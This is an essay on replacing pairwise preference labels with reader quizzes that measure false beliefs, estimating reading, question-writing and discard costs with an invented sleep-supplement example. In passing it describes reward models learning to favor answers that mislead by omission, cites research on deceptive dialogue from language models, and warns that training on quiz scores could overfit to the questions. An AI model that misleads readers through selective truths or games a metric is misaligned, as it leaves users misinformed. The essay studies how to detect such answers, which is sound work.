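# Reader quizzes as training labels: what they cost, and whether language models can take them instead of people

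## What is a reader-quiz label, and what would it replace?

A reader quiz is a short set of questions that tests what a person believes just after reading a text. Developers of language models could use these quizzes to grade the models' answers. If many readers come away from an answer believing something false, the answer gets a poor grade, even when every sentence in it is true. This kind of grade is a belief-based label. It would partly replace the pairwise preferences that developers usually collect from people, which record only which of two answers a rater liked better.

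### Pairwise preferences

To collect a pairwise preference, a developer has a model write two answers to the same prompt and shows both to a rater. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, set up the task in its usual form: the rater reads a prompt and two responses, picks the more helpful response, and then ticks a reason such as "more accurate" or "more concise". From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a language model adapted to output a single number for an answer. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

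$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores $r$ to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The rater doesn't need to know whether an answer is true to follow this procedure. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown, not a correct one. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

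In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot whether a sleep supplement helps people fall asleep. In the only trial, people who took the supplement fell asleep 15 minutes faster at the end than at the start, and so did people who took a placebo. The chatbot writes two answers. The rosy answer reports that people who took the supplement fell asleep 15 minutes faster, which is true, but leaves out the placebo group. The full answer gives both figures and concludes that the trial found no benefit over placebo, but it is twice as long and includes a dull sentence about trial design.

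Suppose 63 of 100 raters prefer the rosy answer because it is direct and easy to read. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 63% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of about 0.53, so the reward model learns to score the rosy answer that much higher than the full one. The other 37 raters may have spotted the omission because the full answer includes the missing fact. If both answers had left out the placebo group, comparing them would not have revealed the omission.

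### Building the label

To make a belief-based label, the developer starts from the facts, here the trial report, and asks which false belief would matter to the person who asked the question. For the supplement, it is the belief that the pills beat placebo. *Identifying Misleading Advertising* (Russo, Metcalf and Stephens, 1981) describes a procedure of this kind for magazine advertisements, which also considers the direction of the error. One advertisement said a banana has 85 calories, when a typical one has 101. The procedure counted a reader's answer as misleadingly false only if it was below 100, because the seller gains when readers think the number is lower than it is and has every reason to correct them when they think it is higher. A chatbot usually has nothing to sell, but someone still has to decide which errors count.

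Next comes the question, with its answer key, the list of responses that count as correct:

*In the trial, did people who took the supplement fall asleep faster than people who took a placebo?* Yes / No / I don't know

The correct answer is "no". A reader who thinks the supplement did worse than placebo will also answer "no", so the question does not detect that error. The third option, "I don't know", is there because people tend to give an answer when asked a direct question, as Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025) explain in *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, a chapter written for judges who have to assess survey evidence. Without that option, a reader who has no idea must guess, and half the guesses would look like false beliefs.

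The developer then randomly assigns each reader one answer to read. Nobody sees both, because a reader of the full answer would learn about the placebo group and could no longer show how the rosy answer affects someone who reads it alone. When the reader has finished, the text disappears, and then the question appears. *KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) used the same order in its test of science news: readers answered the questions from background knowledge, read an article, and answered again without going back to it. Hiding a misleading text also prevents readers from searching it for the word "placebo", failing to find it, and becoming suspicious in a way that they would not at home.

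The false-belief rate is the share of readers who then give a false answer. The rate alone does not show that the text caused the false answers, since some readers will have already believed in the supplement and others will tick "yes" out of habit. Diamond and colleagues describe a general tendency to agree with whatever a yes/no question asserts, and here "yes" is the false answer. The question is also a little leading, because it reveals that there was a placebo group.

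The developer corrects for much of this with control readers, who take the quiz without reading the answer. They bring the same prior beliefs and see the same wording, so the developer subtracts their false-belief rate from that of the people who did read the answer. Survey experts make the same subtraction in false-advertising cases. In a worked example from Diamond and colleagues, 40% of the people who saw a commercial hold the deceptive belief, compared with 8% of a control group, and the difference of 32 percentage points is attributed to the commercial.

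With invented counts of 100 people in each group, the supplement quiz might come out like this:

| Group | "Yes" (false) | "No" (true) | "I don't know" | False-belief rate minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rosy answer | 58 | 12 | 30 | +36 points |
| Read the full answer | 10 | 78 | 12 | −12 points |
| Control readers | 22 | 18 | 60 | – |

The rosy answer won the preference vote 63 to 37, but it gave 36 out of every 100 readers a false belief. The full answer corrected some false beliefs that readers already held.

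The same readers can also serve as the controls if they are tested before they read, as Soós and colleagues did. This halves the number of people to recruit and shows who changed their mind. With misleading texts, though, the first round of questions tips readers off. Someone who has just been asked about a placebo will look for one in the rosy answer, so a separate control group seems safer here.

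### When subtraction hides the problem

Suppose the supplement is already famous, and 80 of 100 control readers answer "yes", as do 82 of 100 people who read the rosy answer. The difference is only 2 points, so the answer looks nearly harmless, even though it left a widespread false belief in place and cited a trial in support of it. Russo and colleagues called this exploitive misleadingness, in which an advertiser makes use of a false belief it did not create. Their remedy was to use a comparison group that reads a corrected version of the same text. The correction should remove the misleading part and change nothing else. For the supplement, the corrected version is the rosy answer plus one sentence about the placebo group. The full answer would be a poor substitute because it also differs in length and tone. If 15 of 100 readers of the corrected version answer "yes", the difference is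 67 points instead of 2.

The control-reader baseline measures how much false belief the answer added, and the corrected-version baseline measures how much the answer could have cleared up but did not. I expect a developer would want both.

### From responses to a score

A developer who only wants to know which of two answers to the same prompt is better doesn't need control readers. Their rate is subtracted from both answers' rates, so the difference is 48 points with the subtraction (36 minus −12) or without it (58 minus 10). Control readers matter when the developer judges an answer on its own or compares answers to different prompts, where people start out with different amounts of false belief.

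A real answer bears on several beliefs at once, so the score has to add them up. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, define a score of this kind for conversations, which they call belief misalignment. They write the truth as a list $\phi$ of facts, each either 0 or 1, and the listener's beliefs as a list $b$ over the same facts. The score is the listener's total distance from the truth after the conversation, minus the distance before it, divided by the number $n$ of things the speaker said:

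$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_{\text{after}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_{\text{before}} \rVert_1\right)$$

Take the single fact "the supplement beat placebo", whose true value is 0. A listener who moves from 0.5 to 0.9 on it after one message has moved 0.4 away from the truth, and the message scores +0.4. Abdulhai and colleagues contrast this with two simpler measures. Counting false statements would give the rosy answer a perfect zero. Measuring how far beliefs moved, in whatever direction, would penalize the full answer for persuading people of something true. (The listener in their work is itself a language model.)

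If a score counts only false beliefs, an empty answer does very well. It adds no false beliefs, so it beats the rosy answer by 36 points. The developer can fix this by also giving credit for true beliefs, using the "no" column of the table as well as the "yes" column, or by keeping the pairwise preference as a second signal of whether the answer was useful. Keeping the preference looks more realistic as a first step, because a quiz covers only the beliefs that somebody thought to ask about, while a rater can react to anything on the page.

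Quiz scores change only the source of the label, so the rest of the training procedure can stay the same. Lambert describes how developers turn scores for single answers into preference pairs by matching the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one. With quiz scores, the full answer becomes the chosen one and the rosy answer becomes the rejected one, and the reward model trains on that pair exactly as it would on a rater's choice.

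### What the text says and what is true

Teachers and researchers have long quizzed people about texts, but nearly always to test comprehension, with an answer key taken from the text. A belief-based label instead uses an answer key taken from facts about the world. The two keys agree when the text is accurate and complete, so it is easy to forget that they are different.

A reader can understand the rosy answer and still form a false belief from it. A comprehension test might ask, "According to the answer, did people who took the supplement fall asleep faster?", with "yes" as the key. A reader who has followed every word gets this right. Asked whether the supplement beat placebo, the same reader may well say "yes" again, because that is the natural conclusion, but this time "yes" is false. Reading more carefully helps only if the reader notices what is missing, which takes some knowledge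 of how trials work. An inattentive reader who took in nothing would probably tick "I don't know" and do better on the placebo question than the attentive reader.

Soós and colleagues built a test of comprehension. They wrote their questions from the abstract of a scientific paper and replaced any that a reader could not answer from that abstract. This rule is sensible for testing whether a news article conveys a paper's claims. But if a developer applied it to the rosy answer, they would discard the placebo question, the only one that reveals the problem.

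Russo and colleagues made the same distinction for advertising. They call an advertisement false if its claims don't match the facts, and misleading if consumers' beliefs don't match the facts. Either can happen without the other. A talking cartoon animal, for example, is literally false but deceives nobody. For the reverse case, they cite a made-up radio commercial for "Eradicold" pills, which invites listeners to get through a winter without colds and tells them to take the pills as directed. It never says that the pills prevent colds, but a listener will readily conclude that they do.

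Most of the evidence on reading times, question quality and simulated readers comes from comprehension tests. Findings about the effort of reading a page or writing a question should apply fairly well to belief-based labels. Error rates should apply less well, because a wrong answer on a comprehension test usually means that the reader missed something, while a reader who missed nothing can still give a wrong answer about the supplement.

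### What the label costs

A developer gets a usable training pair when one rater reads two answers and picks one. A quiz label takes more work in three ways. First, each reader has to read a whole answer and then the questions, and contributes only one set of responses about that answer. Second, somebody has to write new questions and a new key for each prompt, whereas a preference rater can always be asked "which is better?" The quiz writer must also know the facts that a misleading answer would leave out. Third, a quiz needs many readers, because a single "yes" reveals almost nothing about the share of people an answer misleads, and a dependable estimate can take dozens or hundreds of responses.

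These costs multiply, and they grow during training because the model keeps producing new answers that each need new readers. A person who has already seen the placebo question can't fairly test the next answer about the same supplement. Soós and colleagues judged human readers too expensive to use for every article they generated while building their system, so they used a simulated reader, a language model that reads the text and takes the quiz in place of a person. It costs little, works at any hour, and can take the same quiz a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts.

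A simulated reader is useful for this purpose only if it makes the mistakes that people make. Language models in this role tend toward over-accuracy, answering correctly more often than the people they stand for. A model trained on thousands of trial reports may tick "I don't know" where 58 people in 100 tick "yes", and the rosy answer would then pass the quiz.

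## How much reading time and money does a quiz label take?

### The price of a preference

A preference label from an online worker can cost as little as 30 cents. De Langis and colleagues paid 300 people $3 each on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. Each person completed a tutorial and compared ten pairs of responses. A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words, with 84 in the prompt and about 136 in each response. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, so the 3,000 labels cost $900.

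Workers moved the mouse over blurred text to uncover it, which let the researchers time them word by word. They averaged about a third of a second per word. Someone who read all 356 words at that pace would need almost two minutes per pair and would earn only about $9 an hour, not counting the tutorial. Soós and colleagues paid their Prolific readers about $20 an hour, so dollar figures from different studies depend on the wage as well as the amount of work.

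Other estimates vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to collect preference data, estimates that one label takes a trained annotator 10 seconds to 5 minutes and costs $0.10 to $0.70. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate $1.30 to $1.55 a sample by dividing the crowdworker bill of a 2022 project, at least $60,000, by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples the project produced. They paid 1 to 2 cents a sample for preference data that language models both wrote and labeled.

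Labels cost more when the answers are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a document. At $20 an hour, each choice would cost $2.33.

Developers also pay for preferences that they never use. De Langis and colleagues dropped only 1.9% of their trials. But in the commercial market that Lambert describes, a fairly small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 over six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw out a good part of the early batches.

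### Raters who stop reading

The mouse recordings also showed that raters often choose before they have finished reading. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and about 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. De Langis and colleagues think that raters recognize a weak response early and skip the rest.

The full answer about the sleep supplement is long and a little dull, so a rater may lose patience and stop before reaching the placebo figures if they come last. The label is still used in training as if the rater had weighed both answers. Checking for disagreement between raters would not reveal the problem, because raters covered about the same share of the words whether they agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%).

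De Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of each response to encourage raters to finish reading. A belief-based quiz already includes a question about the fact that matters, so skipping text directly affects the label. For example, a reader who misses the placebo sentence may well answer "yes".

Perhaps the developer shouldn't stop quiz-takers from skipping the ends of answers, because people who use chatbots skip them too. If an answer puts its most important fact in the last line and half its readers stop before it, those readers are left misinformed, and the label should reflect that. Forcing everyone to read to the end would make the answer seem more informative than it is. The developer should still remove people who read nothing, and an easy question about the topic is enough for that. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*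 (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used a check of this kind, in which the right option was the most common noun in the text.

Paid readers still don't skip text quite the way users do. A fixed fee per item gives them a reason to hurry, but expecting a quiz gives them a reason to read more closely than someone who just wants to learn how to sleep better. It's hard to say which effect is stronger.

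### One reading instead of two

A quiz reader reads only one answer, so a quiz label takes less time than a preference label when answering the questions is quicker than reading a second answer.

Soós and colleagues timed 30 students reading three kinds of text about the same scientific papers. On average, a news article took 168 seconds, an abstract took 92, and a tweet or thread took 36. These averages are rough because there were so few readers (the 95% interval for news articles is plus or minus 33 seconds). Reading should take about as long whether the questions that follow are about the text or about the world.

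These times leave out the questions, of which there were six per text. Suppose that each takes 15 seconds to answer and that everyone earns $20 an hour:

| Text | Preference: read two texts | Quiz: read one text, answer six questions |
|---|---|---|
| News article | 336 seconds, $1.87 | 258 seconds, $1.43 |
| Abstract | 184 seconds, $1.02 | 182 seconds, $1.01 |
| Tweet or thread | 72 seconds, $0.40 | 126 seconds, $0.70 |

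The 15 seconds per question is a guess, but the result for news articles doesn't depend much on it, because the quiz stays cheaper than a preference label until a question takes 28 seconds. For a tweet the quiz is cheaper only below 6 seconds per question, which is too short for most questions. The preference column leaves out the time raters spend deciding, which makes it too low, but it also counts them as reading everything, which makes it too high.

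A quiz about the supplement might need only two questions. At 15 seconds each, they would take less time than reading a second text in all three rows, even for the tweet, where the total would be 66 seconds instead of 72.

CH-Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that further tasks add little time once a person has done the reading. When their annotators also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, the average time rose 9%, from 419 seconds to 455. The researchers think this is because the annotators had already worked out their reasons when choosing. A quiz question can ask about something the reader has not yet thought about, so it may add more time. CH-Wang and colleagues also wonder whether annotators could read just one response, though they suspect that comparing two makes people read carefully. A quiz might have the same effect with only one response.

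The figures so far are per person, but one rater can compare two texts alone, while a quiz comparison needs at least two readers. For two news articles, two quiz readers cost $2.87 in total and one rater costs $1.87. For two tweets, the totals are $1.40 and $0.40. The quiz prices are minimums, because one reader per answer is far too few for a dependable label.

Some of the extra money buys information that a developer can use again. If seven answers to a prompt each have a quiz score, the developer can compare any of the 21 possible pairs without hiring anyone else. Judging all 21 pairs separately would require 42 readings. (A rater could instead rank all seven answers after reading each one once, so this advantage is smaller than it looks.)

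Control readers skip the text and spend about 90 seconds on the six questions, which costs 50 cents per reader. The same control group can serve as the baseline for every answer to the same prompt. Testing each reader before and after reading, as Soós and colleagues did, adds 50 cents to every reading. If a prompt has two or more answers to score, a control group the same size as each reading group takes less answering time than testing every reader beforehand.

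### Paying for readings that nobody uses

Guo and colleagues ran a larger quiz study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. They took 50 abstracts of medical and biological papers, each with seven plain-language summaries, and wanted five readers per summary, which made 1,750 items at $1 each. After they removed responses with missing values, 1,346 remained. For some analyses they applied a stricter filter, which left 459.

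If the researchers paid for every item, a complete response cost $1.30, and a response that passed the strict filter cost $3.81. A developer may not need to budget for the higher figure, because the filter removed the fastest and slowest quarters of people regardless of how well they had worked. This alone would cut 1,346 responses to about 673. The attention question removed roughly 214 more, about a third of the remainder. If people failed it at the same rate regardless of speed, using that question alone would have kept about 918 responses, at $1.91 each.

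The time limits would also be a poor choice for a belief-based label. The fastest workers include not only people who clicked at random but also ordinary skimmers, whose beliefs a developer needs to know about. The slowest workers include some of the best readers, since Guo and colleagues found that people who spent longer tended to answer more questions correctly. Removing both groups changes whose beliefs the label measures, and it may bring little benefit, since the overall pattern of results was similar with and without the strict filter.

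The $1 also paid for much more than a quiz. Each worker read a summary, said how familiar the topic was, answered three comprehension questions, rated the summary for simplicity and coherence, and answered the attention question. The worker then wrote down everything they could remember without seeing the summary, and gave three more ratings after seeing it again next to the original abstract. A belief-based quiz needs only the reading, the comprehension questions and the attention question, though it would hide the summary before the questions, which Guo and colleagues did not do. It should cost less than $1 at the same rate of pay.

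Discard rates in other studies range from about 1% to more than half. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 experienced fact checkers through Prolific and excluded 4 for failing attention checks. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people work with chatbots, admitted only people with at least 200 completed studies and an approval rate above 99%, then excluded 8 of 188. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), which recruited mostly through Prolific, kept 30 of the 64 people who finished. It dropped 18 for taking less than five minutes on a half-hour task, and 16 for making no changes to the first text they were supposed to edit.

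The cost per usable label is the price of a reading divided by the share of readings kept. The right-hand column uses the $1.43 estimate for a news article with six questions, and both columns include pay for readers whose results are discarded.

| Share of readings kept | Guo and colleagues' $1 item | News-article quiz |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | $1.00 | $1.43 |
| 96%, as in *Is That Clear?* | $1.04 | $1.50 |
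| 77%, complete responses in Guo and colleagues | $1.30 | $1.86 |
| 52%, complete and attentive (estimated above) | $1.91 | $2.73 |
| 26%, the strict filter in Guo and colleagues | $3.81 | $5.46 |

De Langis and colleagues' preference labels cost $0.31 each after discards. The quiz responses in Guo and colleagues appear to cost 4 to 12 times as much. Most of the gap probably comes from the extra tasks, the difference in pay and the time filter. With equal wages and texts of equal length, one quiz reading costs between about 0.75 and just under 2 times as much as a preference label, based on the earlier table.

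A developer can discard less data by hiring only experienced participants, as *Is That Clear?* did. But someone who has completed 200 studies has probably seen many trick questions and may be harder to mislead than the public.

### Readers who can take each quiz only once

Nobody can fairly take the same quiz twice, so the simplest precaution is to use each reader only once, but this wastes a lot of money on getting people started. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) used each reader once to avoid fatigue and learning. Each participant saw a single test sentence, at two words per second, and had five seconds to answer one question about it. For a 20-word sentence, reading and answering take 15 seconds, but the average session lasted 102 seconds because everyone also needed instructions and two practice items. At $20 an hour,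 the other 87 seconds would add 48 cents to every label.

It is cheaper to have each person read one answer to each of many prompts. Soós and colleagues split their 30 students into three groups and their 30 topics into three blocks. One group read news articles for the first block, abstracts for the second and tweets for the third, and the other groups rotated the order. Every student covered every topic once, and every kind of text had ten readers per topic. Each student received a $50 gift card for 30 readings, or $1.67 per reading, and each reading included six questions before the text and six after.

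With this kind of rotation, the ban on reuse adds little to wages but requires a large enough pool of people. Seven summaries with five readers each require 35 different people per abstract, and those 35 could in principle go on to the next abstract. Training requires a much larger pool. If a developer returns to the supplement question ten times, with two new answers each time and 30 readers per answer, that question alone requires 600 different people. Switching to new prompts would reduce the number of readers needed, but someone would have to write new questions.

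Rotation also lets readers learn what the quizzes are about. After a question about a placebo group for a sleep supplement, a reader may look for one in an answer about a cold remedy. This does little harm in a comprehension study, where it mostly makes people read more attentively, but in a study of misleading answers it could hide the effect the developer is trying to measure. Mixing in unrelated topics and keeping sessions short should help. *Is That Clear?* dealt with a similar problem by promising a £0.20 bonus for careful answers and leaving the word "error" out of the instructions, so that people would take the task seriously without hunting for mistakes.

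### When the rater is an expert

The prices above are for ordinary online workers, and specialists cost far more. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks, some made by people and some by AI models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which collected judgments of legal work, reports typical pay of $100 to $150 an hour for lawyers recruited through a data company, while others took part through their law firms' pro bono programs. At those rates, an hour-long comparison costs at least $100, enough for about 70 of the $1.43 quiz readings.

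Developers hire expert raters when ordinary raters can't tell which answer is right. A quiz reader only has to read an answer and report what they now believe, and the expert knowledge goes into the answer key, which somebody writes once per prompt. Someone who designs clinical trials would notice that a favorable answer about sleep supplements leaves out the placebo group, but most people who ask a chatbot about supplements don't design trials. For questions like this, ordinary readers are the right people to test, and they are also cheaper than experts.

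The advantage disappears when the intended reader is a specialist. A misleading legal memo has to be tested on lawyers, because they are the people it would mislead. If 30 lawyers each spend half an hour reading the memo and taking the quiz, at $100 an hour, labeling that one memo costs $1,500.

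## How much work is it to write the questions?

Writing a new quiz for each prompt can cost more than paying the readers, if the developer tests only a few answers per prompt.

### A bad question and a better one

A question about the sleep supplement could go wrong like this:

*How much faster does the supplement help people fall asleep?* 15 minutes / 3 hours / 2 days

The writer took the key (the option marked correct), "15 minutes", from the rosy answer without checking it against the trial, where people on the placebo improved just as much. The wording also implies that the supplement helps, so it gives even control readers the belief that the quiz should detect. The distractors (wrong options) are so silly that anyone can guess the key, and there is no "I don't know" option, so readers who have no idea must guess.

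A better version would be:

*In the only trial of this supplement, what effect did its ingredients have on how quickly people fell asleep?* They made people fall asleep faster / They made no difference / They made people fall asleep more slowly / I don't know

The correct answer is now "no difference", which comes from the trial report, and a sensible person could believe any of the options. The new version also fixes the two weaknesses of the earlier yes/no question by not mentioning the placebo group and by adding a separate option for people who think the supplement slows sleep. The word "ingredients" may still make a careful reader wonder what else could have helped.

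Deciding on the answer key is harder in real life. Two groups in a trial almost never improve by exactly the same amount, so the writer has to judge whether a gap of two minutes counts as no difference. Other trials may also have found different results. If experts would argue about the key, the developer should probably drop the question, because a belief marked false might turn out to be true.

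The "I don't know" option matters a lot in practice. In the human data that Soós and colleagues used to tune their simulated reader, 41% of responses were wrong and another 24% were "I don't know". They counted both as incorrect when calculating accuracy, but recorded them separately to tell ignorance from false belief, a distinction that a belief-based label depends on.

Answers to even a well-worded question can reflect beliefs unrelated to the text. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising in the United States, tested a booklet for a dietary supplement. Of the people who had seen only a cover letter, 15% reported that it made a claim about energy, possibly because they associate any supplement with energy. A developer would need control readers to notice this.

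### Where researchers get their questions

Researchers now mostly let software draft the questions and have people check them. Soós and colleagues generated six questions for each of 30 scientific papers, at three levels of difficulty: two true/false questions about facts stated in the abstract, two multiple-choice questions about stated facts, and two questions that required the reader to combine statements and draw an inference. They checked all 180 questions by hand and replaced any that had more than one plausible correct option or depended on an assumption.

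Checking 180 questions is manageable, but training requires many more. The same project built a training set from 2,747 abstracts, each with its own generated questions. At six questions per abstract, that makes about 16,500, and checking them at two minutes each would take about 550 hours.

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of plain-language health summaries, used people to choose questions as well as check them. GPT-4o wrote ten questions for each of 119 medical abstracts, with plausible wrong answers and instructions to select every correct option. Three medical annotators then chose four questions per abstract. On ten abstracts that all three worked on, their choices overlapped by only 41%, measured as the number of questions two annotators both chose divided by the number at least one of them chose (Jaccard similarity). If the figure is an average over pairs of annotators,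 two annotators typically shared a little over two of their four questions. Random choices would overlap by about 27%.

Chan and colleagues point out that several questions may be equally valid and the measure penalizes every difference. That defence seems fair for a comprehension test, where any four reasonable questions give a rough idea of how much a reader understood. The differences are more worrying for a belief-based label, because an answer may mislead through a single belief, which a quiz could miss. After discussing their disagreements, the annotators divided the other 109 abstracts among themselves, so each quiz depended on one person's judgment. They also focused on each study's motivation and results and left out details of method, which they thought mattered less to the public. The placebo group in the supplement trial could easily count as a detail of method.

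People are not very good at telling which questions work, either. In an early comparison with models that are now old, Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, tested questions about simplified German news articles. Professional course writers had written some, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote the rest. Six volunteers first guessed the answers without the article, then answered again with it, and rated each question's quality. The researchers subtracted accuracy without the text from accuracy with it, to see how much the text contributed:

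| Who wrote the questions | Gain in accuracy from seeing the text |
|---|---|
| Course writers | 29 points |
| GPT-4 | 26 points |
| Llama 2 | 19 points |

The difference between the course writers and GPT-4 is well within the margin of error. The volunteers rated GPT-4's questions highest, even though those questions were easier to guess. Säuberli and Clematide conclude that the volunteers cared more about whether they could answer a question than whether they could guess it. When a question failed even with the text, the most common reason was a wrong answer key, then ambiguous options, then too little evidence in the text.

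To adapt this test to misleading answers, a developer could give some pilot readers the rosy answer and others the corrected version, which includes the sentence about the placebo group. If both groups give about the same share of false answers, the question doesn't detect the omission. Comparing accuracy with and without the text wouldn't work here, because the rosy answer may well make readers less accurate.

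### Misreadings that nobody foresaw

These checks cover only the questions somebody thought to write. The rosy answer might also convince people that the supplement works on the first night, or that it is safe to take with alcohol. If the question writer doesn't foresee those beliefs, the quiz will have no question about them and the answer will lose no points for causing them. Soós and colleagues warn that their results depend on the question set, and that a system trained directly on quiz scores could overfit to the questions.

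You can't list misreadings by logic alone, because readers draw conclusions that don't follow from the text. "People who took it fell asleep faster" does not entail "it works", but most people would hear it that way. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that, in automated fact-checking, a text's implied meaning includes whatever human readers would typically infer from it.

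The FTC has dealt with the same problem for decades. According to its *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002), staff usually establish an implied claim by reading the whole advertisement closely, and they pay for a consumer survey when the meaning is still uncertain. Similarly, if the question writer already knows what false belief an answer invites, an expert could mark the answer down without a quiz. The quiz is most useful when the writer suspects a misreading but can't tell whether 5% or 50% of readers will make it.

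One way to find the unsuspected ones is to ask readers an open question, such as "What did you learn about the supplement?" This method, called free recall, needs almost no writing in advance, and it doesn't hint at the answers because the reader sees no options. Scoring takes more work because someone has to read every response and decide which beliefs it contains, though a language model could do much of the sorting.

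Free recall is a poor way to count beliefs, however, because people leave out most of what they noticed. In the FTC booklet test, 132 people received materials with a disclosure, but only one mentioned it when answering two open questions. Some of the others may have read it and thought it not worth mentioning. A developer who relied on free recall for the supplement would have the same problem. A reader who writes "it's a sleeping pill, there was a study" may or may not think the pill works.

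The usual solution is to ask open questions first and closed ones later. FTC researchers did this within one interview about food advertisements, starting with very general questions and narrowing to a single closed question about the main issue. "Start with open questions and test a lot" is also the first lesson in Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of a classic book of experiments on survey wording. For a quiz label, the developer could ask 20 or 30 pilot readers the open question, then ask everyone else closed questions about the points those readers got wrong, with their wrong answers among the options.

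Language models can also suggest how readers might misread a text. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models describe what a person would conclude from a news headline and picture alone, and then from the full article. They classed the headline as misleading if the two conclusions differed greatly. In one example, the headline and picture suggest a coordinated crackdown on criminals, while the article is largely about public concern over aggressive operations against ordinary immigrants. A developer could do the same with a chatbot's answer and the trial report, then write a question about each difference.

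Three human annotators agreed with the models' labels more than 94% of the time. But Li and colleagues had already removed every case where their two models disagreed, so the test covered the clearer cases. The annotators were judging the models' account of what readers would think, and nobody quizzed ordinary readers who had seen only the headline.

The collection in *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) is even closer to ready-made quiz questions. It has 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated, and most come with a statement of what a reader would probably conclude and another of what the evidence supports. For example, one social media post gave accurate poverty figures for the Trump and Biden presidencies but left out the pandemic and temporary relief programs. A reader would probably conclude that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it. In a quiz, that conclusion would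 be the false option, and the statement of what the evidence supports would provide the correct answer.

Five recent models tried to write the conclusion a reader would likely draw from each message, using the message and a short description of its context but not the fact-check. Between 84% and 97% of their attempts fully matched the reference. This is encouraging, but a model had drafted the references and people had checked them, so the score measures agreement with a model's edited guess about readers. Also, only 63 of the messages were not misleading at all. Yi found that models were bad at recognizing those, so for ordinary chatbot answers they would probably suggest many misreadings that no reader would make. These would do fairly little harm, since each adds one question that nearly everyone gets right. Missing a real misreading is worse because nothing in the results would reveal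 it.

A model can also draft the options for such a question. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) builds a dataset about implied meaning by having a model write a passage and a statement that the passage implies without saying it. The model then adds a statement that the passage makes explicitly, one that it leaves undecided and one that it contradicts. A quiz writer would still have to check each statement against the facts, since a statement that contradicts the rosy answer may be true.

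### One set per prompt, or one per answer?

Professional test questions are expensive. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) examines the costs of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests school students across the United States. Writing and reviewing one multiple-choice question for it costs $1,000 to $2,500. Piloting adds $25,000 to $35,000, and about half of new questions fail at that stage. The panel believes that other testing programs pay between a few hundred dollars and just under $3,000 per question, including piloting.

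At $1,000 to $2,500 each, two questions for each of 10,000 prompts would cost $20 million to $50 million before any piloting. A developer's questions don't need to meet NAEP's standard, because they don't have to compare students fairly across a whole country and over many years. But even a modest question takes time to write, and the cost per label depends on how many answers are labeled using the same question.

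If a writer earns $50 an hour and readers earn $20, a shared set of two questions costs about $193. The writer spends an hour on the evidence and the answer key, an hour drafting, and an hour going through the free-recall responses of 30 pilot readers, which comes to $150. The pilot readers cost about $38, and a control group of 30 people adds $5.

Alternatively, the writer studies the evidence once, for $50, and then spends half an hour on each new answer, writing two questions about what that particular answer implies. Each answer then costs $25 for the writer and $5 for control readers, who have to take the new questions. With $n$ answers, the two methods cost the same when

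$$193 = 50 + 30n$$

which gives $n \approx 4.8$. From the fifth answer onward, the shared set is cheaper:

| Answers tested per prompt | Question cost per answer, shared set | Question cost per answer, separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $193.00 | $80.00 |
| 2 | $96.50 | $55.00 |
| 5 | $38.60 | $40.00 |
| 20 | $9.65 | $32.50 |
| 100 | $1.93 | $30.50 |

For comparison, paying 30 people to read an article-length answer and respond to two questions about it costs about $33. If a prompt has only two answers, writing the questions they share costs almost three times as much per answer as paying the readers. If a developer returns to the same prompt ten times during training, with two new answers each time, the questions cost less than $10 per answer.

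If a language model drafts the questions, both methods get cheaper. The shared set takes the writer an hour less, so its cost falls to $143. If the writer spends only five minutes checking the questions for each answer, the separate sets cost about $9 per answer on top of the initial $50, and the break-even point moves to 11 answers. Both methods still require an hour of studying the evidence, unless the developer also trusts a model to write the key.

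Separate sets also make answers harder to compare, which these prices don't reflect. If readers of two answers take different quizzes, one answer may score worse only because its questions were harder. A fair comparison requires everyone to take both sets. With 20 answers and two questions per answer, each reader would spend ten minutes answering 40 questions. The shared set avoids this, but it can miss a misreading that only one answer causes. The FTC researchers caution that subtle changes to the wording or placement of a claim could significantly affect how people interpret an advertisement, so even similar answers may be misread in different ways.

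A shared set of questions with an occasional addition looks like the best compromise. But if the writer discovers a new misreading after testing ten answers, the earlier readers won't have seen the question about it. Retesting those ten answers with 30 new readers each would cost about $305, even if the quiz had only the new question.

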